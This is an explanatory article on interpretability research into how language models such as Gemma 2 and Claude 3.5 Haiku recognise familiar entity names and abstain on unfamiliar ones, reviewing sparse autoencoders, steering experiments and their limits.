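# Known-name recognition and default abstention in language models: the circuits behind some invented answers

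## How a language model handles a question about a named subject

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and most people encounter one as a chat assistant that answers questions. Some of its answers are fluent but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) highlights an important group of hallucinations, in which the model answers a question even though it lacks the information needed. Many such questions concern an entity, the field's word for a named subject such as a basketball player, a film, a song or a city.

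Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, have found signals in several language models that mark whether a name is familiar. In Anthropic's chat assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku, they have also found a pathway that produces "I can't answer" by default, and familiar names switch it off. Some invented answers may arise because a name is familiar enough to switch off this pathway even though the model lacks the fact in question. Weighing the evidence for this account requires knowing how a language model turns a question into an answer and how researchers interfere with that process.

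### From text to a prediction

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". No single token identifies him, so the model has to combine the four before it can use anything it has stored about him.

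The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied has 48 layers and GPT-J has 28. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream, computes something and adds the result back. The stream does no computing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. If $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the vector at position $i$ before layer $\ell$, then

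$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the contribution of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each head assigns weights to the current token and every earlier one, but no later ones. It mixes what it reads at those positions according to the weights and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. An MLP layer transforms the information already at a single position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Golden Gate Bridge". An attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, and an MLP layer then combines them into a stronger signal for the bridge itself.

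After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Information from earlier tokens can therefore affect the next token only if attention heads carry it to the final position.

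### Why a base model guesses, and what chat training changes

A base model is trained only to continue text. Its developers adjust its parameters so that it gives the highest possible probability to a large collection of existing writing, predicting each token from the tokens before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

Pretraining rewards plausible continuations. After the words "He was born in the city of", nearly every document continues with the name of a city, so a good base model puts nearly all its probability on cities, whether or not its training data contained anything about the man. The softmax function spreads all the probability over ordinary tokens, with no separate output for a missing answer. A base model could still continue with words that admit ignorance, but authors rarely write them at that point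 in a sentence, so a guess is the better prediction.

A chat model is the same network trained further to act as an assistant. Developers use this stage partly to teach abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues cite the technical report on Google's open Gemma 2 models, whose developers found that training data encouraging refusals improved the models' factuality scores. They add that Meta's developers documented a similar step for its open Llama 3.1 models.

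Ferrando and colleagues call abstention "knowledge refusal" and distinguish it from safety refusal, in which a model declines because a request is harmful. A chat model is abstaining when it replies that it has no information about a certain player. When it refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it is making a safety refusal and may well have the information.

### Three kinds of question

Questions about named subjects fall into three groups, according to what the model has stored:

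- Unknown name. A user asks when the basketball player Wilson Brown was born. Ferrando and colleagues use this name for a player who does not exist, so the model has nothing to recall and should abstain.
- Known name, known fact. A user asks which sport Michael Jordan played. The training data repeats the answer countless times, and the model should simply give it.
- Known name, unknown fact. A user asks how many spectators came to Michael Jordan's fourteenth game as a professional. Somebody may have recorded the number, but a model is unlikely to have memorised it, and it should abstain although the name is famous.

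A name is "known" or "unknown" here only relative to a particular model. A novelist famous in one country may be unknown to a small model trained on little text from that country. Researchers therefore have to check what a model can recall before they sort names into groups, and they do not all use the same test.

The question about attendance at Michael Jordan's fourteenth game is difficult because a model can recognize his name without knowing the answer. A signal that tracks only how familiar a name is will distinguish Jordan from Wilson Brown, but it will be the same for a question about Jordan's sport as for one about that game's attendance.

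### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues traced the route by which GPT-2 and GPT-J retrieve a stored fact. Their test sentences name a subject and a relation and leave out an attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the missing attribute is Apple. They collected about 1,200 sentences for each model, all of which the model completed correctly, and then blocked parts of the computation to see which ones the correct answer needed. The process they describe has three steps:

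1. Early layers enrich the vector at the last token of the name with many facts about the subject.
2. Attention heads carry the relation to the final position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in later layers extract the matching attribute from the name's vector and add it to the final position.

To examine the enrichment, Geva and colleagues translated the vector at the name's last token into vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output, and looked at which tokens scored highest. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the highest-scoring tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", although the sentence need not have mentioned any of them. They then measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost half. In GPT-2, MLP layers contribute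 most of this enrichment. Setting their contributions to zero at the name's last token for ten consecutive early layers lowered the share by about 88% on average, whereas doing the same to the attention contributions lowered it by less than 30%.

To trace how information moves, researchers blocked attention from the final position to chosen words over a window of neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the name, which express the relation, cut the probability of the correct answer by 35 to 45%. Blocking the name's tokens cut it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked at later layers. This order is consistent with the relation reaching the final position first and then determining what the attention heads take from the name.

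In the last step, the model selects an answer from the attributes associated with the name. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 sentences, at least one attention layer made a contribution to the final position whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer. MLP layers did this in 31.3% of sentences. Before the attention layer acted, the correct attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average among tokens ordered by their association with the name's vector, so the heads do more than pass on the strongest association.

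Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, divided such heads further, using prompts like "plays the sport of". Some heads draw mainly on the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, including those irrelevant to the question. Others draw mainly on the relation and do not particularly favour the correct attribute, and a mixed group draws on both. Together, their contributions add up to favour the right token. This would also explain why wrong guesses so often have the right form, since the relation heads can raise the scores of sports after "plays the sport of" even when the name contributes almost nothing.

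Other models handle these questions in broadly the same way but with different components. In two sizes of Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads extract attributes and move them to the final position. The language models in *Too Late to Recall* (2025) all depend on early layers at the tokens of the name and middle-to-late layers at the last positions. The early components that matter most vary more between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early MLP layers does the most damage in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, while early attention layers matter more in Llama 3.2 3B and in most models in the Qwen family.

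The look-up has been hard to analyze in finer detail. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer factual recall down to single neurons, using athletes and their sports as the test case, but judged that they had fallen short. They could not trace the look-up to particular neurons or even to one layer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) instead searched for the smallest set of layers through which a name's vector must pass for the model to recall a given fact. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these sets often skip layers, and the attribute is fully available by the early-middle layers.

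This research has two limits that matter for invented answers. First, Geva and colleagues kept only sentences that the models completed correctly, so their three steps describe successful recall. Ferrando and colleagues criticize earlier work in general for explaining how models recall known facts while mostly leaving out hallucinations and refusals. Second, attention runs only backwards, so the vector at the last token of a name cannot depend on the words after it. In a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan's", the model processes the name in the same way whether the next words concern his sport or the attendance at a game. A familiarity signal at that position therefore cannot reflect which fact is required, and later layers have to establish whether the model has that fact.

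### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers looking for a familiarity signal must pick it out of the residual stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single dimension seldom has a clear meaning. A model appears to represent more properties than its vectors have dimensions, so each property is spread over many dimensions and each dimension helps represent many properties. Researchers therefore look for features. Ferrando and colleagues note in their primer that the word has no universally accepted definition, but it usually means a property of the input that a human can interpret. In most of the work on familiar names, a feature is a direction in the vector space, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

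A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such directions without being told which properties to look for. Researchers train it on a large sample of vectors from a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which used dictionaries of about 131,000 features, introduced the variant that Ferrando and colleagues later used on Gemma 2.

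The first half of the network, the encoder, takes a vector $x$ and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ hold numbers that the autoencoder learns. JumpReLU is a threshold rule. A score above the feature's threshold $\theta$ passes through unchanged, and any other score becomes zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the surviving strengths:

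$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d$ of one feature, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. In the second, $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ counts the features with a strength above zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The two terms conflict because using more active features makes the copy more accurate but harder to read.

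An invented example shows the calculation. Suppose the vector is $x = (3, 0.5)$, the dictionary has three features, and the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of $x$ and the feature's direction. The constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are zero, every threshold is 1, and $\lambda = 0.5$. For comparison, the example also applies plain ReLU, an older rule that only replaces negative scores with zero.

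| Invented feature | Direction | Score | Strength with plain ReLU | Strength with JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Music | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| City | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

With JumpReLU, only "sport" is active, and the decoder returns $3 \times (1, 0) = (3, 0)$. The reconstruction error is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the penalty for one active feature is 0.5, so the loss is 0.75. With plain ReLU, the weak "music" score also stays active. The reconstruction is then exact, but the penalty for two active features brings the loss to 1.0.

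Plain ReLU could remove "music" if the encoder lowered every score by 1. The strength of "sport" would then drop from 3 to 2, the copy would become $(2, 0)$, the error would be 1.25 and the loss 1.75. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they use a separate threshold because it removes weak false positives without shrinking the strengths of the remaining features. On Gemma 2 9B, their autoencoders matched or beat the two leading alternatives in accuracy at the same level of sparsity, and their features scored about the same in human and automated ratings of interpretability.

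A person would have to supply the labels "sport" and "music" in the table. An autoencoder produces numbered directions, and researchers work out what each one responds to by reading the texts that activate it. Ferrando and colleagues searched such a dictionary for features that are active on familiar names and inactive on unfamiliar ones, and for features with the reverse pattern. The research on Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a related network, the transcoder, which imitates the computation of MLP layers with sparse features, and maps how those features affect one another in attribution graphs.

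### Steering and ablation

A feature can be active whenever a model abstains without causing the abstention. Unfamiliar names often consist of unusual tokens, so a feature that responds only to unusual tokens would be active on most of them. The model might abstain for a different reason, and its later layers might not use the feature. To test whether the feature causes the abstention, researchers change its activation while the model runs and see whether the output changes.

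Steering adds a feature's direction to the residual stream, or subtracts it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the feature's direction in the decoder and $\alpha$ is the amount of it to add. Since the decoder writes a vector as a sum of directions, adding $\alpha d$ raises the strength of that feature by $\alpha$. In the invented example, steering towards "music" with $\alpha = 2$ turns $(3, 0.5)$ into $(3, 2.5)$. The "music" score of 2.5 is well over the threshold, so every later layer receives a vector in which the feature is active. If a model starts to abstain on questions about famous players after such a change, the direction can influence abstention.

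Steering is weaker evidence when $\alpha$ is large, because the resulting vectors may be ones the model never produces in ordinary use, and a large enough change in almost any direction may disturb its answers. Experimenters therefore repeat the procedure with random directions of the same size and check that the chosen feature has an effect that the random ones lack. Even if it does, the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on the feature when nobody is steering it.

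Ablation addresses that question by removing something. In the invented example, ablating "sport" means subtracting $3 \times (1, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 0.5)$. Researchers can also ablate a whole component, as Geva and colleagues did when they set the MLP contributions in GPT-2 to zero. The primer by Ferrando and colleagues lists gentler substitutes for zero, such as the component's average value over many prompts or its value on another prompt. Using the value from another prompt is a form of activation patching, and its effect can be very specific. In the primer's illustration, replacing one MLP layer's output with its output from a different prompt changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France".

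Ablation can also mislead. Setting a component to zero may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself, so the damage may come more from the unusual input to later layers than from the loss of the component. A small change after ablation does not prove that the component had no role, because later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, an effect interpretability researchers call self-repair. Steering along a direction may produce abstention on nearly every question while removing the same direction changes little, for instance because the model has a second mechanism that produces the same response.

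## Features that mark known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando and colleagues posted their study in November 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, which have roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters. These models suited the study because Gemma Scope, a public collection, already included a trained sparse autoencoder for every layer. They searched for features in the base models, which had not been trained to abstain, so pretraining on ordinary text was enough to produce whatever the features respond to.

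### Sorting names by what the model can recall

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of four types of entity from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, and collected several attributes for each name.

| Type | Names | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
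| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues turned each attribute into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and let the model complete it. They checked the answers with fuzzy string matching, which accepts spellings close to the correct one. They labeled a name known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped names with exactly one right answer. They used half of the names to find the features, 10% to choose settings and 40% for tests.

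The same film can therefore be labeled known for the 9B model and unknown for the 2B model. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels will also contain errors. A model may correctly guess an attribute of a name it has no information about, or miss the tested attributes while having other facts about the name. Some attributes are easier to guess than others, since the spelling of a city's name often indicates its country and many films are dramas.

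The number of attributes matters as well. Suppose a model has no information about a name and guesses each attribute correctly one time in ten, independently of the others. It gets two or more right about 11% of the time with six attributes, as for a film, and about 3% of the time with three, as for a player. The known films may therefore include more lucky guesses than the known players.

Dropping the names with one right answer also removes the borderline cases, so the two remaining groups are easier to tell apart than known and unknown names in ordinary questions.

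### Scoring every feature

Ferrando and colleagues ran the prompts through the model and took the residual stream vector at the last token of each name. In every layer, they passed this vector through the autoencoder and recorded which features were active. For feature $j$ in layer $\ell$, let $f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$ be the share of prompts with known names on which the feature is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$ the share of prompts with unknown names. The separation scores are the two differences:

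$$s^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}, \qquad s^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$$

A feature that is active on every known name and no unknown name has a known score of 1. A feature that is active on all names or on none scores 0. All activations above the threshold count equally, whatever their size.

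They wanted a feature that works for every type of entity, so they computed the score separately for each type $t$ and kept the lowest of the four. The feature with the highest lowest score won:

$$\text{known-name feature} = \underset{\ell,\,j}{\arg\max}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{known},\,t}_{\ell,j}$$

They chose the unknown-name feature the same way, using the unknown scores. They first excluded every feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. A feature that common probably responds to something other than names.

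Suppose a feature is active on 97% of known films and 2% of unknown films. Its known score for films is 0.97 − 0.02 = 0.95. The table compares it with three other invented features.

| Invented feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films only | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.3% |
| All but cities | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
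| All four types | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.6% |
| Common text pattern | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 6.0% |

The selected feature covers all four types, and its lowest score of 0.50 is the highest among the features that pass the 2% filter. The common text pattern has a higher lowest score, but the filter removes it. The films-only feature has the highest single score in the table but was not selected because it does not separate known from unknown cities at all. Ranking by average score would have favoured it.

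The rule favors breadth over accuracy on any one type. This makes sense because a signal that the model has facts about a name should not depend on whether the name belongs to a film or a city. A feature that works only for films might instead respond to something peculiar to well-known film titles.

### What the search found

In both Gemma models, some features are active almost exclusively on known names and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues tracked the five best features in each layer of the 2B model. For all four types of entity, the scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The most general features, those whose lowest score across the four types is highest, are also in the middle layers. The 9B model shows the same pattern. Ferrando and colleagues suggest a hierarchy in which early layers hold weaker, more specialised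 features and middle layers hold better ones that apply to every type. This order fits factual recall, in which early attention heads must first combine information from a name's tokens at its last token.

In the 2B model, the top-ranked known-name feature is active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James, San Francisco, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top-ranked unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan", Wilson Brown, a city called "Anthon", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The altered titles are more informative than the misspelled player, because a feature that responded only to odd spelling would also be active on "Joordan". "20 Angry Men" consists of common words and differs from the real title only in the number, so the feature has to depend on the combination of words.

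Ferrando and colleagues also tested the two features on sentences that a language model wrote about other subjects. Some mention real companies, apps, monuments and scientific theories, and others mention made-up things such as the sacred grove of Elthalas or an alloy called Quixium. The researchers conclude that the features are highly general. But these sentences are only illustrations and don't provide an error rate, and many of the invented names are easy to recognize as invented.

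The search gave similar results in Llama 3.1 8B, using another group's autoencoders. The best and most general features were again in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues consider this replication important because the two model families, and their autoencoders, differ substantially in architecture. However, the Llama feature for unknown names is less selective, activating on 2.6% of tokens in a sample of web text, compared with 0.5% for its counterpart in Gemma 2 2B. It would have failed the 2% filter on that sample, but Ferrando and colleagues applied the filter to text from the Pile.

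### Songs from after the training data

A better check uses names that are very unlikely to be in the models' training data. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 titles of songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff, and counted how often each feature was active.

| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
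| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

In all three models, the unknown-name feature is active far more often than the known-name feature. This evidence, which does not rely on the Wikidata labels, supports the reading that the features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names. Ferrando and colleagues caution that some of the titles may overlap with the training data. A new song can also share its title with an old one or with a common phrase.

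The two features are far from reliable detectors. In Gemma 2 2B, at most 59% of the new titles activate either feature, so at least 41% activate neither. Because both features can be inactive for the same name, an inactive unknown-name feature is poor evidence that the model has any facts about that name.

In Gemma 2 9B, the known-name feature is active on about 62 of the 283 titles. Some of these may be reused titles that the model has good reason to treat as familiar. Others may be false recognitions, which matter for explaining invented answers because a model that recognizes a name but knows no facts about it should abstain and might not.

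### Fame, spelling and predictable names

The labels "known" and "unknown" depend on whether the model answers questions about a name correctly. Known names also belong to more famous subjects, appear more often in the training text, and have more familiar spellings than unknown names. A feature that tracked any of these properties could have a high separation score.

Fame is the hardest factor to separate from knowledge. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B about 12,000 factual prompts built from Wikidata and grouped the subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views. The model answered correctly on 5% of the prompts about the least viewed subjects and 52% of those about the most viewed. A feature that tracked only popularity would therefore correlate well with correct answers.

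It would also be active on many wrong answers. Cheang and colleagues separated out errors in which the model relies heavily on its associations with the subject, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned alongside his name. These errors rose from 1% of the prompts in the least viewed group to 14% in the most viewed. This problem only partly affects the rule that Ferrando and colleagues used, because the model must recall two attributes of a name for it to count as known. The name still counts as known if the model gets its other attributes wrong.

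Popular names are also easier to predict as strings of text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the average log-probability that 22 language models assign to the tokens of a name and compared it with the name's Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. For example, "Jordan" is easy to predict after "Michael", while "Brown" is only one of many names that could follow "Wilson".

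A name's spelling and length can also reveal whether it is real or invented. In Polish tests on athletes, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that the number of tokens in a name partly separates famous names from made-up ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) divides its trick questions by whether the name sounds invented. "Karvistan", in a question about its capital, does, while the "Treaty of Valmora", in a question about who signed it, is meant to offer no such clue. The set also includes Vanuatu, a real country whose name might sound invented.

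The unknown names in the Gemma experiments come from Wikidata, and most belong to real people, places and works, which makes them easier to compare with known names. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper on making a model forget selected information, uses the same method to find its own "recognition latents", but its unknown set consists of synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez". Researchers can be confident that the model has no facts to recall about such names, but the names then differ from famous ones in spelling and in whether they are real, as well as in fame.

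Ferrando and colleagues tested one of these rival explanations, the token likelihood hypothesis, which holds that the features merely reflect how well the model could predict the current token from the ones before it. They ran the three models on a broad sample of web text and compared each feature's activation at each token with the probability the model had given that token. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.067, which they call negligible. They also found no substantial correlation with the predictability of the surrounding tokens or with the model's uncertainty about the next one. They note that tokens on which the unknown-name features are active tend to be less predictable than average, but call the effect modest.

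Low correlations are weaker evidence than they seem when a feature is rarely active. If a feature is active on a share $q$ of all tokens, always at the same strength, its correlation with token probability is

$$r = g\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $g$ is the difference, in standard deviations, between the average probability of tokens with the feature active and that of all other tokens. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens, so the square root is about 0.077. The reported correlation of 0.067 would correspond to a gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Real activations vary in strength, so this is only a rough estimate. For the unknown-name feature in the same model, the correlation is zero, so the estimated gap is also zero.

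The test therefore does not show whether the known-name feature depends partly on predictability. The last token of a famous name is predictable as well as familiar, so correlations over general text cannot separate the two effects. Comparing known and unknown names that the model finds equally predictable would be a more direct test.

Other evidence suggests that real names do give a model something invented ones lack. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) subtracts the internal vector for one prompt from the vector for another and translates the difference into the model's vocabulary. One pair of prompts introduces Nikola Tesla and a fictional inventor, Ludvig von Vogelkirche, and each prompt ends with "invented the". In a late layer, the real names contributed facts, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie, while the fictional names contributed only fragments of themselves.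 This counts against the idea that models handle names purely by their spelling. However, the facts appeared late in the computation, so the result does not establish that the middle-layer features in Gemma 2 respond to whether the model has facts about a name.

The selection method also calls for some caution, because ranking thousands of features by how well they separate two sets of texts will pick up unintended differences between the sets as well as the intended one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) looked for reasoning features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features. It kept the 100 features with the strongest contrast for each of two datasets, then examined 40 of those that seemed to depend on context. A language model judge attributed all 40 to confounds, 34 of them with high confidence.

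Requiring a feature to work on players, films, cities and songs protects against some confounds. A feature for sports vocabulary, for example, would fail on cities. The requirement doesn't rule out fame as a confound, because all four types include famous and obscure examples. A feature that works on these four types may also fail on others. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 features for a related property, whether a question is answerable, and found that they transferred inconsistently between datasets.

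### The claim of self-knowledge

The abstract on the conference website states that the results show models can have self-knowledge. In the published paper, Ferrando and colleagues write more cautiously that the results suggest models "might have self-knowledge", by which they mean "internal representations about their own capabilities". They add that this kind of awareness need not imply any other kind and may be specific to factual recall.

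The feature search does not fully support even this narrow claim. The features activate at the last token of a name, so they can at most indicate that the model tends to know facts about Michael Jordan, not whether it knows the particular fact the user then asks for. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for signals of uncertainty that appear after the whole question.

It is also unclear whether the features represent a property of the name, such as how common it is in text, or a property of the model, namely whether it can recall facts about that name. The model can usually recall facts about common names and not about rare ones, so a search that compares well-recalled names with unrecalled ones can't easily separate the two properties. They should differ for a name that appears in thousands of lists with no details attached, or for an obscure person whose short biography the model has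 memorised. If the known-name feature were active on the obscure person and inactive on the name from the lists, the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger.

Another test would compare two models with different training data. If only one could recall facts about a singer, the features in each model should follow that model's own recall, even though the singer's fame is the same for both.

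When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer questions even about well-known players. This fits either reading, since chat training could have tied abstention to a signal of low popularity as easily as to a signal of missing facts.

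## What happens when the Gemma features are turned up or removed

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the features they had found affect a model's behavior. They changed each feature while the model processed a question and counted how often it abstained. For the main abstention test, they used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B instead of the base models.

### Steering and removal in the chat model

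The researchers turned their unfinished sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and gave the model 100 questions about unknown names. They counted a reply as abstention if it contained one of a set of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. Without intervention, the model abstained on some, but not all, of the questions about each type of name.

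The researchers then steered the model with one feature at a time, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the model abstain almost 100% of the time for players, films, cities and songs, including famous names. When asked where LeBron James was born, the unmodified model answered Akron, Ohio, but the steered model replied that it couldn't provide personal details.

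Turning up the known-name feature lowered abstention slightly. In the paper's example, the unmodified model declines to give a birth date for the non-existent player Wilson Brown, while the steered model calls him a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. This is the kind of invented answer the familiarity account predicts, but the small change in the overall rate means most replies stayed the same. With only 100 questions and a starting rate of about a third, chance alone can move the measured rate by several points.

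Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-name direction from the model, and abstention fell sharply. As a control for steering, they turned up ten randomly chosen features at the same layer and strength and reported the average. They do not report removing a random direction as a control for the removal result.

These results fit default abstention only loosely. Turning up the known-name feature eliminated little of Gemma's abstention, while removing the unknown-name direction eliminated a lot. If Gemma abstained unless a familiar name stopped it, turning up the known-name feature should have eliminated much of the abstention. Gemma looks more like a model that answers unless something marks the name as unfamiliar. However, the known-name feature may be only one of several familiarity signals, so its weak effect doesn't rule out default abstention.

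The effects were weaker in the other two models, though Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B already abstained on a high share of questions about unknown names, so Ferrando and colleagues added questions about known names, where abstention had more room to rise. Turning up Llama's unknown-name feature raised abstention, and removing that feature's direction lowered it. Turning up the known-name feature did not lower abstention, even though the high starting rate left room for a fall. The steering results therefore give the weakest support to the claim that familiarity suppresses abstention, which is the claim most relevant to invented answers.

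### How large the push is

Ferrando and colleagues used a steering strength $\alpha$ of 400 to 550, which they chose on a separate set of questions. This is about twice the length of the residual stream vector in the steered layers, so the steered vector consists mostly of the added direction. If the original vector has length 1 and the added vector is perpendicular to it with length 2, their sum has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$. Gemma 2 rescales its vectors before every attention and MLP layer, so in this example the original content, including any facts about the name, reaches the next layer at about 45% of its usual strength. A random direction of the same size dilutes the content just as much.

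*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article about steering a model towards a chosen concept with sparse autoencoders, reports that steering works best at about half the typical size of a layer's activations and that the range of workable strengths is narrow. The steering in the Gemma tests is about four times as strong, relative to the model's own activations.

An example in the appendix of Ferrando and colleagues' paper shows how the replies change with steering strength. The question is where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, and his name is unknown to Gemma 2 2B.

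| Strength $\alpha$ | Reply of the chat model, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to such information |
| 400 | Found nothing about a player of this name |
| 500 | Calls him a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Cannot give his birthplace |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 to 1,000 | Renames him "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |
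| 1,100 | Links "Leo Barnhart" with baseball |

In this example, the model begins to abstain at a strength well below the chosen range. At 500, which is within that range, it makes up a fact. This is clear because all the players in the data set are basketball players. At the highest strengths, it produces garbled text.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, compared the push with the values the unknown-name feature takes when nobody is steering it. Adding $\alpha d$ to the residual stream changes a feature's score by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$, where $w$ is the feature's direction in the encoder. In the "sport" and "music" example, this came to exactly $\alpha$. For the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, $w \cdot d$ is about 0.2825, so a strength of 400 raises the score by

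$$400 \times 0.2825 = 113$$

On 400 questions about unknown names, the score at the last token of the name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 without steering. Steering raised the median to 117.8, about 3.7 times that maximum.

### Repeating the test with natural values

Che and Li first repeated the published steering at a strength of 400 on 400 questions about unknown names. Abstention rose from 33% to 79% overall, and by 42 to 52 points for each type of name. This confirms the main effect, although 79% is well short of the published figure of almost 100%. Part of the gap arises because Che and Li had a language model judge the replies, and it did not count a reply as abstention if it also gave a substantive answer. When they applied the original phrase matching to the same replies, abstention was 92% with steering and 32.5% without. Phrase matching therefore overstates abstention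 mainly when the model is steered, possibly because some steered replies use the stock phrases and then answer anyway.

In a second experiment, on 400 new questions, they set the unknown-name feature to a fixed value only at the last token of the name.

| Value of the unknown-name feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the 95th percentile of natural values | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

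The 1.5-point increase at the high natural value has a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so the true increase may be zero. Abstention clearly rose only at the value far outside the natural range.

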